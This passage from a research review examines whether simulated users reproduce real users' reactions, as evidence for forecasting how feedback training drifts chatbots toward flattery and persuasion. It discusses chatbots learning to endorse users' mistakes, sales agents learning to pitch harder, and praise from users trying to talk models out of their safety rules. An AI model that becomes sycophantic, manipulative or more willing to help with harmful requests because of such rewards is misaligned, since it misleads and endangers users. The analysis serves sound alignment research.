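*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. The Decoder reports that the study found emotional attachment in one in 1,200, dependency in one in 2,500, and users treating Claude as an authority over them in one in 3,900. A thousand conversations would include about three with a severely vulnerable user and probably none with a dependent one. These rates are per conversation, so they can't be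 compared directly with OpenAI's, which are per person.

All these rates are uncertain. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000, the false alarms alone would exceed the 0.07% rate that OpenAI reports for psychosis and mania. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change substantially.

The rates also don't measure how many users are gameable. The 2% in the simulation by Williams and colleagues is about thirteen times OpenAI's figure for heightened attachment, but many people who are not in crisis may reward flattery, and some people in crisis may hate it. A person's vulnerability can also change. OpenAI's figures cover a single week, and someone who is well one month may be desperate the next. If personas stay the same through every round of training, the simulation leaves out people who become vulnerable while using the product.

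I know of no evidence that persona generators produce such users at realistic rates.

Zollo and colleagues measured how much their PersonaHub users disagreed, but not whether any of them were in distress. At the rate OpenAI reports, even a sample of real people as large as Park's would include only one or two with heightened attachment, too few to learn how such people rate answers. A model that pulls personas towards the average and towards respectable answers may also portray a person in crisis as too calm.

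Researchers can deliberately add vulnerable users to a simulation. OpenAI similarly tests new models on more than 1,000 hard conversations about each kind of distress, and warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic. But when a chatbot learns from simulated users' feedback, overrepresenting vulnerable users will distort how it treats everyone if it can't tell which users are vulnerable. If half the simulated users were emotionally attached, a researcher would have to weight each of their ratings about 1/670 as much as an ordinary user's to restore the real proportions.

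### When the persona becomes someone else

Even a population that starts with the right mix of people may not keep it. *The Illusion of Intervention* gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and the other keeps it general. The persona doesn't specify how fit he is, so the language model fills that in from the conversation. It may portray him as a serious athlete when he talks to the technical coach and as a man who rarely exercises when he talks to the other. If he likes one coach better, that may be because the coach is better or because the model has made him easier to please.

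In a real trial, a coin toss decides which coach each man gets, so both coaches see the same mix of athletes and other men. A language model has learned from text in which people mostly choose what they read and whom they talk to. Technical talk about training is therefore evidence that the listener is an athlete. Write L for what the persona states, X for everything else about the man and a for the coach he gets. The two experiments average his ratings over different people:

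real trial: people drawn from P(X | L)

simulated trial: people drawn from P(X | a, L)

The extra a makes the simulated trial an *observational study*, one that compares groups who may have differed from the start. Suppose athletes rate the technical coach 8 and the general one 7, while other men rate them 5 and 6. If 30% of men are athletes, the general coach wins a real trial with an average rating of 6.3 to 5.9. Now suppose 80% of the simulated men given the technical coach are athletes, compared with 10% of those given the general one. The technical coach then wins by 7.4 to 6.1, even though simulated athletes and non-athletes rate both coaches exactly as their real counterparts would.

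To detect this, the researchers ask simulated users about traits that the experiment could not have changed, such as race or citizenship. They ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer can't influence another. They compare the answers under the two conditions using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's share. If 40% of simulated users are Democrats under one condition and 55% under the other, and the rest are all Republicans, the distance is 0.15. Even if the population is the same under both conditions, chance makes the distance slightly larger than zero.

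The study ran this check on six language models. In one experiment, simulated users read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then answered a survey question about illegal immigration. In two others, they talked to an assistant instructed to be positive or negative about a book or film. In most cases, user traits that should have stayed fixed differed between conditions. Two of the weaker models showed very little difference in the film experiment, but they were also the worst at recalling their personas in a separate test. Better models may drift more because they are better at inferring what kind of person would be having a given conversation.

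The survey check included opinions on terrorism and gun violence, which a statement about border security might also change in real people. Differences in race or citizenship are much clearer evidence that the simulated person has changed.

The proposed remedy is to specify more of the persona so that the model has less to fill in. The researchers ask the simulated user about two further traits under both conditions, pick one of the answers for each trait at random, add it to the persona and rerun the experiment. They repeat this until the distance is small enough. Adding general facts such as region, income and education sometimes made the drift worse at first. Questions related to the experiment, such as how often someone reads reviews before choosing a book, worked better. The measured effects changed over the first few repetitions and then settled, which suggests that drift had been distorting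 them. With one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the procedure made little difference in the book and film experiments.

Making the two groups alike does not make them realistic. In the coaching example, picking answers evenly from both conditions would make 45% of the men athletes, halfway between 10% and 80%. The general coach would then win by 0.1 instead of the true 0.4. The procedure would correct the direction of the effect but not its size, because only data on real men can show that 30% of them are athletes. The study treats realism as a separate problem and does not compare its simulated effects with those in real people.

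Every retrained chatbot in a feedback loop is a new condition, so user drift can occur in each round. If a more flattering chatbot turns a simulated user into someone who enjoys flattery, his ratings will make the next chatbot more flattering still, and the simulation will exaggerate the chatbots' shift toward flattery. The simulation will understate that shift if the user becomes suspicious of praise instead. *The Illusion of Intervention* did not retrain its assistants, so the size of this effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it by having the same personas talk separately to the original chatbot and the latest one, then asking them after each conversation about traits that no conversation could change.

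## How simulated users object, leave and give ratings

A simulated population can have the right mix of people, all staying in character, and still train a chatbot in the wrong direction by reacting wrongly to its answers. A star rating for a film or a product is a single judgment of something finished, whereas people using a chatbot may rate an answer, argue with it, leave, or carry on without showing what they thought. A developer can turn any of these into a reward.

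### The same tasks with people and simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play customers of an airline or an online shop. The 165 tasks came from τ-bench, the public test whose shopping tasks Seshadri and colleagues used to compare dialects. For each task, three people each chatted with an agent built on GPT-5.2, with instructions to, for example, book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. After each conversation, people answered a survey about how efficient and human-like the agent was and whether they would use it again, and language models rated the same conversations.

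To summarise the results, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index, the plain average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them compare how often people and simulated users do something. If people do it at rate H and simulated users at rate M, the score is

100 × 2 × (the smaller of M and H) / (M + H)

For example, 15.3% of people's messages contained a polite word such as "please", compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 48. The fifth score is 100 minus the calibration error in the agent's success rate, the measure that Seshadri and colleagues used. The sixth is 100 minus the average distance between simulated and human survey answers, as a percentage of the scale. The table compares the scores of the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, with the agreement between separate groups of people.

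| Part of the index | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, punctuation, repetition | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | How much detail customers give, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Hedging, certainty, questions | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | The agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
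| Ratings | Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Communication style accounts for about two-fifths of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7. The ratings matter more for forecasting drift, because a chatbot would learn from them. Claude 3 Haiku matched people's ratings better than any other model (78.3) but came 26th of 31 on the index, so choosing a simulator by its overall score could mean choosing a worse rater. The index also compares mostly averages, so it tests level fidelity, and a simulator could score 100 on style without reacting when the agent's answers get worse.

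The models rated the agent higher than people did. Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose overall scores were too high by 18% of the scale. One question asked whether the agent seemed human, with "no", "partially" and "yes" scored as 0, 1 and 2. GPT-5.1's average was 1.11 points higher than people's. The maximum was 2, so people must have averaged below "partially". However, GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

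If simulated users overrated every answer by the same amount, the bias would cancel out in training. The published error scores combine this constant bias with errors that vary between conversations, so they don't show how much the ratings would distort a feedback loop. But on a three-step scale, a bias of more than one step leaves little room to rate a better answer higher.

Simulated customers were also easier to serve. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of people and with up to 77.8% of simulated customers. People often gave details only when asked, and 29% of their messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Automatic checks of the outcome can't replace users' opinions, because people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's check had marked as failures.

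More capable models were not reliably more faithful. Among OpenAI's models, the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, and Claude Opus 4 (59.2) scored below Claude 3 Haiku (61.8). Models trained specifically to imitate users, such as UserLM (62.0), did no better.

UserLM did far better in a different test. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, with seven simulators' attempts at the same tasks. The researchers sorted users' messages by the feedback they contained, such as praise, criticism or a request to try again. The total variation distance between the real and simulated mixes of feedback was 6.7 points for UserLM and 25 to 45 for the prompted models, which gave far too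 much praise.

The two results are compatible because UserLM learned from WildChat, which supplied some of the test conversations, and is poor at following the long instructions that τ-bench gives its customers. A simulator's score on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another. Even UserLM only loosely reproduced how the frequency of feedback varies by subject. Across 16 subjects, from nutrition to job applications, its feedback frequency had an average correlation of 0.59 with that of real users, compared with 0.29 to 0.45 for the prompted models.

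### Objecting to what the assistant says

An objection is one of the clearest signals in a user's next message. Huang searched WildChat for conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Simulators were given each conversation up to and including that reply and wrote the user's next message. For each real and simulated message, a language model labelled whether the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on the original position.

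| Who replied | Objected after a challenge | Objected after an endorsement | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

The figures for real users and GPT-6 Luna come from 1,777 conversations, and those for the Claude models from about 195. Sonnet and Opus objected far more often than real users did but reacted to a challenge about as strongly, so their effect fidelity was better than their level fidelity, while Luna had neither kind of fidelity.

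Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, because an outside observer never sees anything cross the edge and the hole evaporates first. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

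Huang had a language model judge whether the assistant's position was correct in each conversation. The table below counts the user as wrong when the assistant correctly disagrees. This is approximate, because some "incorrect" challenges were unwarranted objections or refusals rather than factual errors.

| The user's position | What the assistant does | Real users object | GPT-6 Luna objects |
|---|---|---|---|
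| Wrong | Agrees | 12.2% | 58.1% |
| Wrong | Disagrees | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Right | Agrees | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Right | Disagrees | 23.8% | 48.8% |

Sycophancy is most harmful when the user is wrong. Real users objected 7 percentage points less often when the assistant agreed with their mistake than when it corrected them, whereas Luna objected 37 points more often. If a developer penalised answers that drew objections, training on real users' objections would teach the assistant to endorse mistakes, while training on Luna's would teach it to correct them.

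The formula from the second section gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. Suppose the assistant agrees with 10% of users' mistakes, an objection lowers an answer's reward by one point, and β is 5. One round of training on real users would raise that rate to about 14%, and one round with Luna would cut it to about 2%. A forecast based on Luna would therefore get the direction of drift wrong. A test that used only correct claims would not reveal the problem, because both populations reward agreement when the user is right.

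GPT-6.1 Sol would make the same mistake, although it looks fairly realistic in the first table. It objected to 51% of endorsements judged incorrect and 26% of challenges judged correct. A simulator can therefore react to challenges in nearly the right way overall and still reward the wrong behaviour on false claims. Sonnet and Opus also objected more when the assistant was wrong, but Huang does not give their rates for the four cases.

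These comparisons are between different conversations, since nobody randomly assigned assistants to agree or disagree. The analysis of correctness was also unplanned, and the model that judged correctness is from the same family as Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 separately judged 150 of the challenges. Based on its judgments, real users and Luna both objected more often to incorrect challenges (27% for real users, 50% for Luna) than to correct ones (14% and 25%), and the difference was larger for Luna.

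The finding that Luna ignores disagreement is less certain. After a challenge, 21% of its replies complained of being misunderstood, often starting with "I meant", compared with 6% of real users' replies. Huang did not count these as objections, but many were. Counting 30–50% of them reduces Luna's shortfall in objections from 12 points to 5–8, and counting all of them removes it. Even then, Luna objects more often when the assistant agrees with a false claim (62%) than when it corrects one (41%), while real users do the opposite (16% and 25%).

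Luna may be reacting with knowledge that the real user lacked. Telling Luna to use only what the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, reduced how often it objected when the assistant endorsed a mistake from 57% to 41%, still more than three times the rate among real users. Luna disputed challenges it judged wrong almost as often as before, so extra knowledge can't fully explain its reactions. Showing it real users' replies brought its overall rate of objection closer to theirs but did not make it more sensitive to being challenged.

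### Too agreeable and too argumentative

Zhou and colleagues found simulated users too cooperative, while four of Huang's five simulators objected too often. The studies measured different things, so these findings don't necessarily conflict. Zhou and colleagues counted words, including accusations such as "useless" and "unacceptable". A simulated user who writes "Thank you, but I don't think that's quite right" would count as polite by that measure but as objecting by Huang's. The situations also differed, because a customer returning an air purifier has been given a goal, and there is no theory, such as one about black holes, for a well-informed model to correct. Huang's simulators were also newer models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

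A single correction factor can't make simulated users' reactions match those of real users, because the gap between them varies from case to case. To match real users, Luna's rate of objecting would have to be multiplied by 0.91 when the assistant corrects a mistake, by 0.21 when it endorses one, and by 0.49 and 0.44 in the other two cases. In customer service, simulated users make too few accusations, so the factor for those would have to be above 1.

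Scaling all objection rates by one factor also cannot correct the direction of drift. If Luna's rates were halved, it would object to 29% of endorsed mistakes and 11% of corrections, so training would still favour corrections. A different factor for each situation would work, but estimating these factors requires knowing how real people react in each situation. For a chatbot that has already drifted, the simulation was supposed to predict those reactions.

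Changing the prompt can also make simulated users more like people in some ways and less like them in others. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors, then tested it on 50 tasks. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% among people, and emotional messages became rarer instead of more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

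### Leaving

People who dislike an answer can also leave without replying. How this affects training depends on how the developer interprets their silence. Suppose a pushy answer annoys 30 of the 100 people who get it, and 20 of them leave while 10 complain. A developer who looks only at replies finds complaints in 10 of 80 replies, or 12.5%. If the simulated versions of all 30 stay and complain, the complaint rate is 30%, and the answer looks less rewarding than it would in the real data. If the developer instead rewards long conversations, the simulation makes the answer look more rewarding because it misses the 20 departures.

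Simulated users tend to stay in conversations. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave nine language models the first message and answer from each of 2,000 WildChat conversations, and asked them to write the user's next message or end the conversation. The models continued between 87% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. They also timed their endings badly, stopping about as often in conversations that real users had continued as in those that real users had ended. People given the same task predicted the endings better than chance. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but Luna also seldom declined to reply.

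It is harder to tell whether someone is losing interest before they leave. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used conversations that ended in real decisions. In them, a Chinese matchmaking service used a language model to sell its services to parents looking for partners for their adult children. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 led to a payment. Chen cut each buyer's record at the first payment so that later messages could not reveal the outcome.

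Chen cut off 374 of these conversations at three points each and had Claude, prompted with the parent's profile, write the parent's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from 0 for resisting to 4 for deciding to buy. The simulated messages averaged 0.09 steps higher than the real ones for parents who later bought and 0.40 steps higher for those who did not. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated parent asked "How much?" Among the non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages and 13.5% of simulated ones showed resistance, while 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones showed the parent weighing up a purchase.

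Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or silent removed nearly all its excess keenness on average. With this instruction, the simulator was 0.10 steps too keen for non-buyers and 0.19 steps too reluctant for buyers. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other, because the gap between them hardly changed.

That conclusion is too strong, since even a perfect simulator would show such a gap. Suppose that after identical conversations, half the parents reply "busy" and never buy, while the other half ask the price and do buy. A simulator that receives only the conversation has no way to distinguish the two groups. At best, it can write "busy" half the time for everyone, so its replies show too much interest for the non-buyers and too little for the buyers. The instructed simulator's errors have this pattern, so they may come from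 missing information about what each parent privately wanted rather than from an inability to simulate losing interest.

Without the instruction, the simulated customers were too keen on average, and this is a real error. Their reaction to sales tactics is also a real error, and it doesn't depend on knowing who later bought. The table shows what customers did after three kinds of message from the sales agent, again without the instruction.

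| The agent's previous message | Number | Weighing up a purchase: real | Simulated | Resisting: real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 85 | 3.5% | 4.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Sales pitch | 161 | 45.3% | 75.2% | 11.8% | 5.6% |
| Push to close the sale | 169 | 41.4% | 52.1% | 18.9% | 10.7% |

Real customers were 42 points more likely to consider a purchase after a pitch than after a neutral question. For simulated customers, the difference was 71 points. An agent rewarded for signs of interest would therefore learn more quickly to pitch when trained with simulated customers than with real ones.

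Simulated customers resisted less than real ones after every kind of message, but a push to close raised resistance by the same 8.3 points in both groups, compared with a neutral question. The exact match is partly luck, because there were only 85 neutral questions. Still, an agent penalised for resistance would learn roughly the right lesson about pushing from these simulated customers, so they can be adequate for one reward signal even when they are misleading for another.

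These results come from one Chinese service where parents often refuse indirectly, and a language model did the scoring. Chen also measured only the next message in real conversations. The error could grow over a whole simulated conversation, because a simulated customer who asks the price instead of writing "busy" would invite another pitch.

### The few who give feedback

Most real users never give developers feedback on an answer. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in 38,992, or just under 4%. The feedback was often as short as "wrong". Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers to good feedback. One was verifiability, because someone who can't check an answer has little basis for criticising it.

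Real users seldom judge an answer but often ask for something different, so counts that define feedback broadly enough to include these requests are much higher. Liu and colleagues (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025) read 109 conversations and marked every user message that rephrased a request, corrected the assistant, asked for something missing or expressed praise. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained such feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

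A developer has to extract that feedback from millions of conversations automatically. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages the researchers had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out were not feedback. A simulated user that returns a number from 1 to 10 removes this step, so the simulation may show faster drift than the same preferences would cause in a real product.

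The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users tended to praise the assistant for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and used praise as encouragement. Training on praise could therefore make a chatbot more willing to help with harmful requests. Polite simulated users with ordinary requests would not produce this change, even if they rated ordinary answers realistically.

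Liu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on feedback extracted from real conversations. They used KTO, the method that produced such fast drift in Williams and colleagues' work. Vicuna's score on a benchmark of short questions stayed the same or rose slightly, but its score on harder questions fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on which collection of conversations the feedback came from. Mistral mostly improved. The benchmarks measure quality rather than manipulation, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat the training over several rounds. Still, these mixed results add to the doubt about using clean simulated ratings to predict how fast a model learns from real users.

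Real feedback is more informative than those results imply, according to *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026). The researchers had language models revise answers that real users had criticised, with or without showing them the criticism. Seeing the criticism raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Some gain is inevitable, because a model that has read a complaint can address it directly.

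Another language model then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the revision based on the feedback had fixed the problem, this judge preferred it just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. These percentages are rough because human readers often disagreed with the automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed in these real conversations. In a cleaner test with deliberately damaged answers, the judge did better but still chose correctly only 55% of the time for the large model.

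A simulated user faces the same difficulty as that judge, because it has to notice a fault before it can complain. Luna objected to factual mistakes that real users let pass. These results suggest that simulated users would also overlook faults that matter to the person who needed the answer. Both errors change which answers get rewarded, as do artefacts such as GPT-4o's preference in PRISM-X for whichever chatbot came first.

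Even accurate feedback misleads when the people who give it are not typical of all users. Suppose 5,000 answers receive 17 thumbs-up and 33 thumbs-down. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate, 34% of the answers were good. If dissatisfied users are about 9.5 times as likely to rate, 83% were good. The ratings fit both explanations equally well. An earlier publication from the same team as *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* reported these two percentages for the deployed system mentioned in the second section, though the 83% is itself an estimate.

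In that team's experiment, raw ratings were off by 25 to 43 points, and statistical corrections alone still left errors of 22 to 33 points. Adding rough knowledge of how often users press each button, and how much more often they press thumbs-down, reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. The choices about whether to rate were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on people.

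The same ambiguity affects anyone who tunes simulated users to reproduce a product's ratings. The simulated users could match the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down while being far harder to please than real users and equally likely to rate whether or not they were satisfied. Such a simulator would also get the feedback gap wrong. Suppose a flattering answer satisfies 90% of real users and a frank one 80%, and dissatisfied users are 9.5 times as likely to rate. Then 49% of the ratings for the flattering answer are positive, compared with 30% for the frank one, so a 10-point gap in satisfaction becomes a 19-point gap in ratings. If the developer discards unrated answers, the difference in who rates is enough on its own to make the reward for flattery almost twice as large as it would be in a simulation where users are satisfied as often as real users but always rate.

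## Users who change their behaviour to steer the system

People can give a thumbs-up to show what they thought of an answer or to get more answers like it. *Strategic behaviour* means acting now to change what a system does later. For example, a listener behaves strategically if she skips a song she enjoys because she fears the app will otherwise keep playing it. Gameable users don't behave strategically, because they react to what a chatbot does without planning ahead. Most people who object to an answer just want a better one in the same conversation.

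Most research on strategic users concerns *recommender systems*, programs that choose songs, videos or products for people based on their past behaviour. Users can benefit quickly from steering these systems because their clicks change their own feeds.

### Less enjoyment today for a better feed tomorrow

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model a platform and its users as players in a repeated game. In the simplest version, a user tries to maximise

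enjoyment today + w × enjoyment later

where w is the weight she gives to the future. A naive user has a w of 0 and watches whatever she likes. Because "later" covers every day to come, w can be greater than 1. If she values each day at two-thirds of the day before, all later days together count twice as much as today.

Suppose a woman joins a video app. On the first day, it shows her 10 comedy clips and 10 woodworking clips, and she would enjoy 8 of each. She gains 1 point for each clip she enjoys, loses 1 point for each clip she watches without enjoying, and gets 0 points for each clip she skips. If she watches at least twice as many woodworking clips as comedy clips, the app shows her 20 woodworking clips on the second day, and she enjoys 16 of them. Otherwise, it shows her 20 clips from the popular feed, which is full of football, and she enjoys 10.

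| | Comedy watched | Woodworking watched | Points, day one | Points, day two | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 8 | 8 | 16 | 10 | 21 | 26 |
| Strategic | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 |

When w is above two-thirds, she does better by skipping four comedy clips she would have enjoyed. An app that treats her clicks as an accurate record of what she likes will then estimate that she likes 40% of comedy clips, when she actually likes 80%. Given her real tastes, the app could have shown her both kinds of clip on both days, for a total of 32 points.

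The app in this example is not designed to exploit her. In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) assume that the platform's goals match its users' goals, and find that some users still misrepresent their tastes if they care enough about the future. They also show that, with two kinds of user, each person would do at least as well if others of the same kind stopped misrepresenting their tastes. If every woodworking fan skips comedy, the app's data suggest that woodworking fans dislike it, so a woodworking fan who watches a few comedy clips looks even more like a football fan.

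In their numerical example, a minority avoids mainstream content entirely and watches everything in its own category, including clips it dislikes. The example contains errors, including a formula that makes the minority more than half of all users, so its exact prediction is less reliable than the general result. One remedy they propose is for the platform to promise to ignore views of content that nearly everyone likes. The woman could then watch all eight comedy clips without affecting her feed, although the app would have less data about her.

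Haupt and colleagues also surveyed 100 American TikTok users, and about 60% said they did things to shape their feeds. One person reported watching videos in the "correct" categories to the end even when they were uninteresting. If TikTok had a mode that recorded nothing, 28 said they would watch things they currently avoid or explore more widely. These are self-reports from crowdworkers who were older than typical TikTok users.

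### A music player that pretended to learn

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people change their behaviour to steer a recommender system. The researchers built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs, recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657 of them. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, so attempts to steer it could not change what anyone heard during the sessions.

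At the start, half the participants read that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what music people in general like. In the first session, everyone used the player as they would use Spotify. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest got no new information.

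The table shows how each message changed behaviour in the second session. The first two columns compare behaviour with that of people who got no new information, and the third with that of people who did not expect recommendations.

| | "Likes matter more" | "Listening time matters more" | "You will get recommendations" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Average listening time per song | No clear change | No clear change | About 18% shorter |
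| Variation in listening time | About 18% less (not significant) | About 22% more (not significant) | About 26% less |

People who read that likes mattered to the algorithm pressed like or dislike for 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who read that listening time mattered. Both groups heard songs from the same pool, and the algorithm did nothing in either case. A developer comparing only these averages could easily conclude that the first group had heard better or more provocative music.

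Some participants may have treated the message as an instruction and followed it. If strategy were the only cause, the messages about likes and listening time should have had a larger effect on people who expected recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no clear difference. Following instructions less easily explains two other results. The message about listening time reduced likes and dislikes without mentioning them, and the promise of recommendations increased them without saying which buttons mattered. The promise may also have made people more attentive, which could increase likes and dislikes without any strategy.

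The experiment counted likes and dislikes together, so it shows that people signalled more but can't show whether any signals were false. The evidence of false signals comes from a survey afterwards, in which one participant said they had liked a song they hated by the band Blink-182 because they wanted to hear more punk. About 47% of participants described clearly strategic behaviour on real platforms. That figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it classified as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between sessions.

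### Training a system for other people

The woman with the video app wants a better feed for herself, but people also give up money to train systems that only others will use. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10. If the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

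In the first experiment, with 213 people, about half knew that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the others did, but treated fair offers the same way. In a second experiment, people did this even when they would never meet the AI. The stakes were small in the first experiment, where the bonus was 5% of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents.

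In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman and colleagues report five experiments with similar results. They also invited participants back and told them their choices would no longer train anything, but those who had trained the AI kept their new behaviour. Telling users that their feedback trains a model could therefore change their behaviour even after they stop seeing the message.

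People also adjust their feedback to how well a learner is already doing. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had online workers train a virtual dog whose behaviour was programmed in advance. For the same final action, feedback tended to be positive if the dog had behaved badly earlier and negative if it had behaved well. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as rewarding improvement over the learner's current competence.

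If users of an improving chatbot become stricter about every answer by the same amount, the change cancels out in the formula from the second section. But a developer who combines ratings from several rounds may have high early ratings and low later ratings for the same answer. In the combined training data, the stricter standards would look like a change in taste.

### Helpers and trolls

Chatbot users usually have less to gain from steering than users of a recommender system, unless the chatbot remembers individual users. Each thumbs-up is one of a huge number, and any benefit arrives weeks later in a model that everyone shares. But the ultimatum game experiments suggest that some people would try to steer a shared model anyway, and not always to improve it.

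*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides users into *helpers*, who give honest feedback, and *trolls*, who give careless or malicious feedback. The paper studies conversations with BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages to be poor quality. They judged 42% of those, or about 13% of all human messages, to be rude or inappropriate.

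To see how much damage trolls could do, the researchers trained a small model to recognise unsafe messages. When trained on honest labels from helpers, it misclassified 4% of test messages. They then replaced half the users with invented trolls of various kinds and tried to filter out the bad data.

| Error rate | Trolls who reverse 80% of their labels | Trolls who write only subtly unsafe messages and call them safe |
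|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels one by one | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users, then remaining suspicious labels | 12% | 28% |
| Remove troll data with perfect knowledge | 8% | 5% |

Looking at each user's whole record helped against the first kind of troll because people who mislabel one message tend to mislabel others. It also identified more of the bad messages in the BlenderBot 3 conversations. Both filters in the table failed against the second kind of troll and made the model worse than it was with no filter.

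A simulation of such a filter needs users who behave consistently from one conversation to the next. If a language model generates each rating independently, users have no consistent record for the filter to check. The filter could remove honest people with unusual tastes, because it treats frequent disagreement with a model trained on everyone's data as a sign of trolling. When all the users were helpers, filtering users and labels raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

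Ju and colleagues did not measure how many real users try to corrupt training. The BlenderBot 3 data contained no ratings from the users themselves, and someone who is rude to a chatbot may just be bored or annoyed. They also did not retrain a model repeatedly, so the study does not show whether the damage would accumulate.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, for one method of combining different people's preferences, a single strategic rater can ruin the trained model in the worst case. A worst-case result is little help in predicting what usually happens, and a company can limit how much any one account affects training.

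### How chatbot users settle into habits

To steer a system well, people have to keep learning how it responds. Long records of chatbot use suggest that most people stop experimenting early, at least with how they word requests. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users. It separated the task in each opening message from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you help me", and counted how many kinds of task and how many kinds of wording each person had used.

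Among 2,032 long-term users, new tasks kept arriving at a steady rate, while new wordings soon became rare. The fitted curves are

kinds of task ≈ 0.645 × sessions + 0.898

kinds of wording ≈ 1.004 × log(sessions + 0.768) + 0.450

After 20 sessions, the average user had brought roughly 14 kinds of task but used only three or four kinds of wording. Each user settled into a personal habit rather than converging with others on one best way to ask. People who used certain words in their first five sessions later used them 6 to 49 times as often as people who had not. Part of that difference comes from habits people brought with them, such as being polite to everyone. The link between early and later use remained strong after a statistical adjustment for each user's general tendencies, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish cause.

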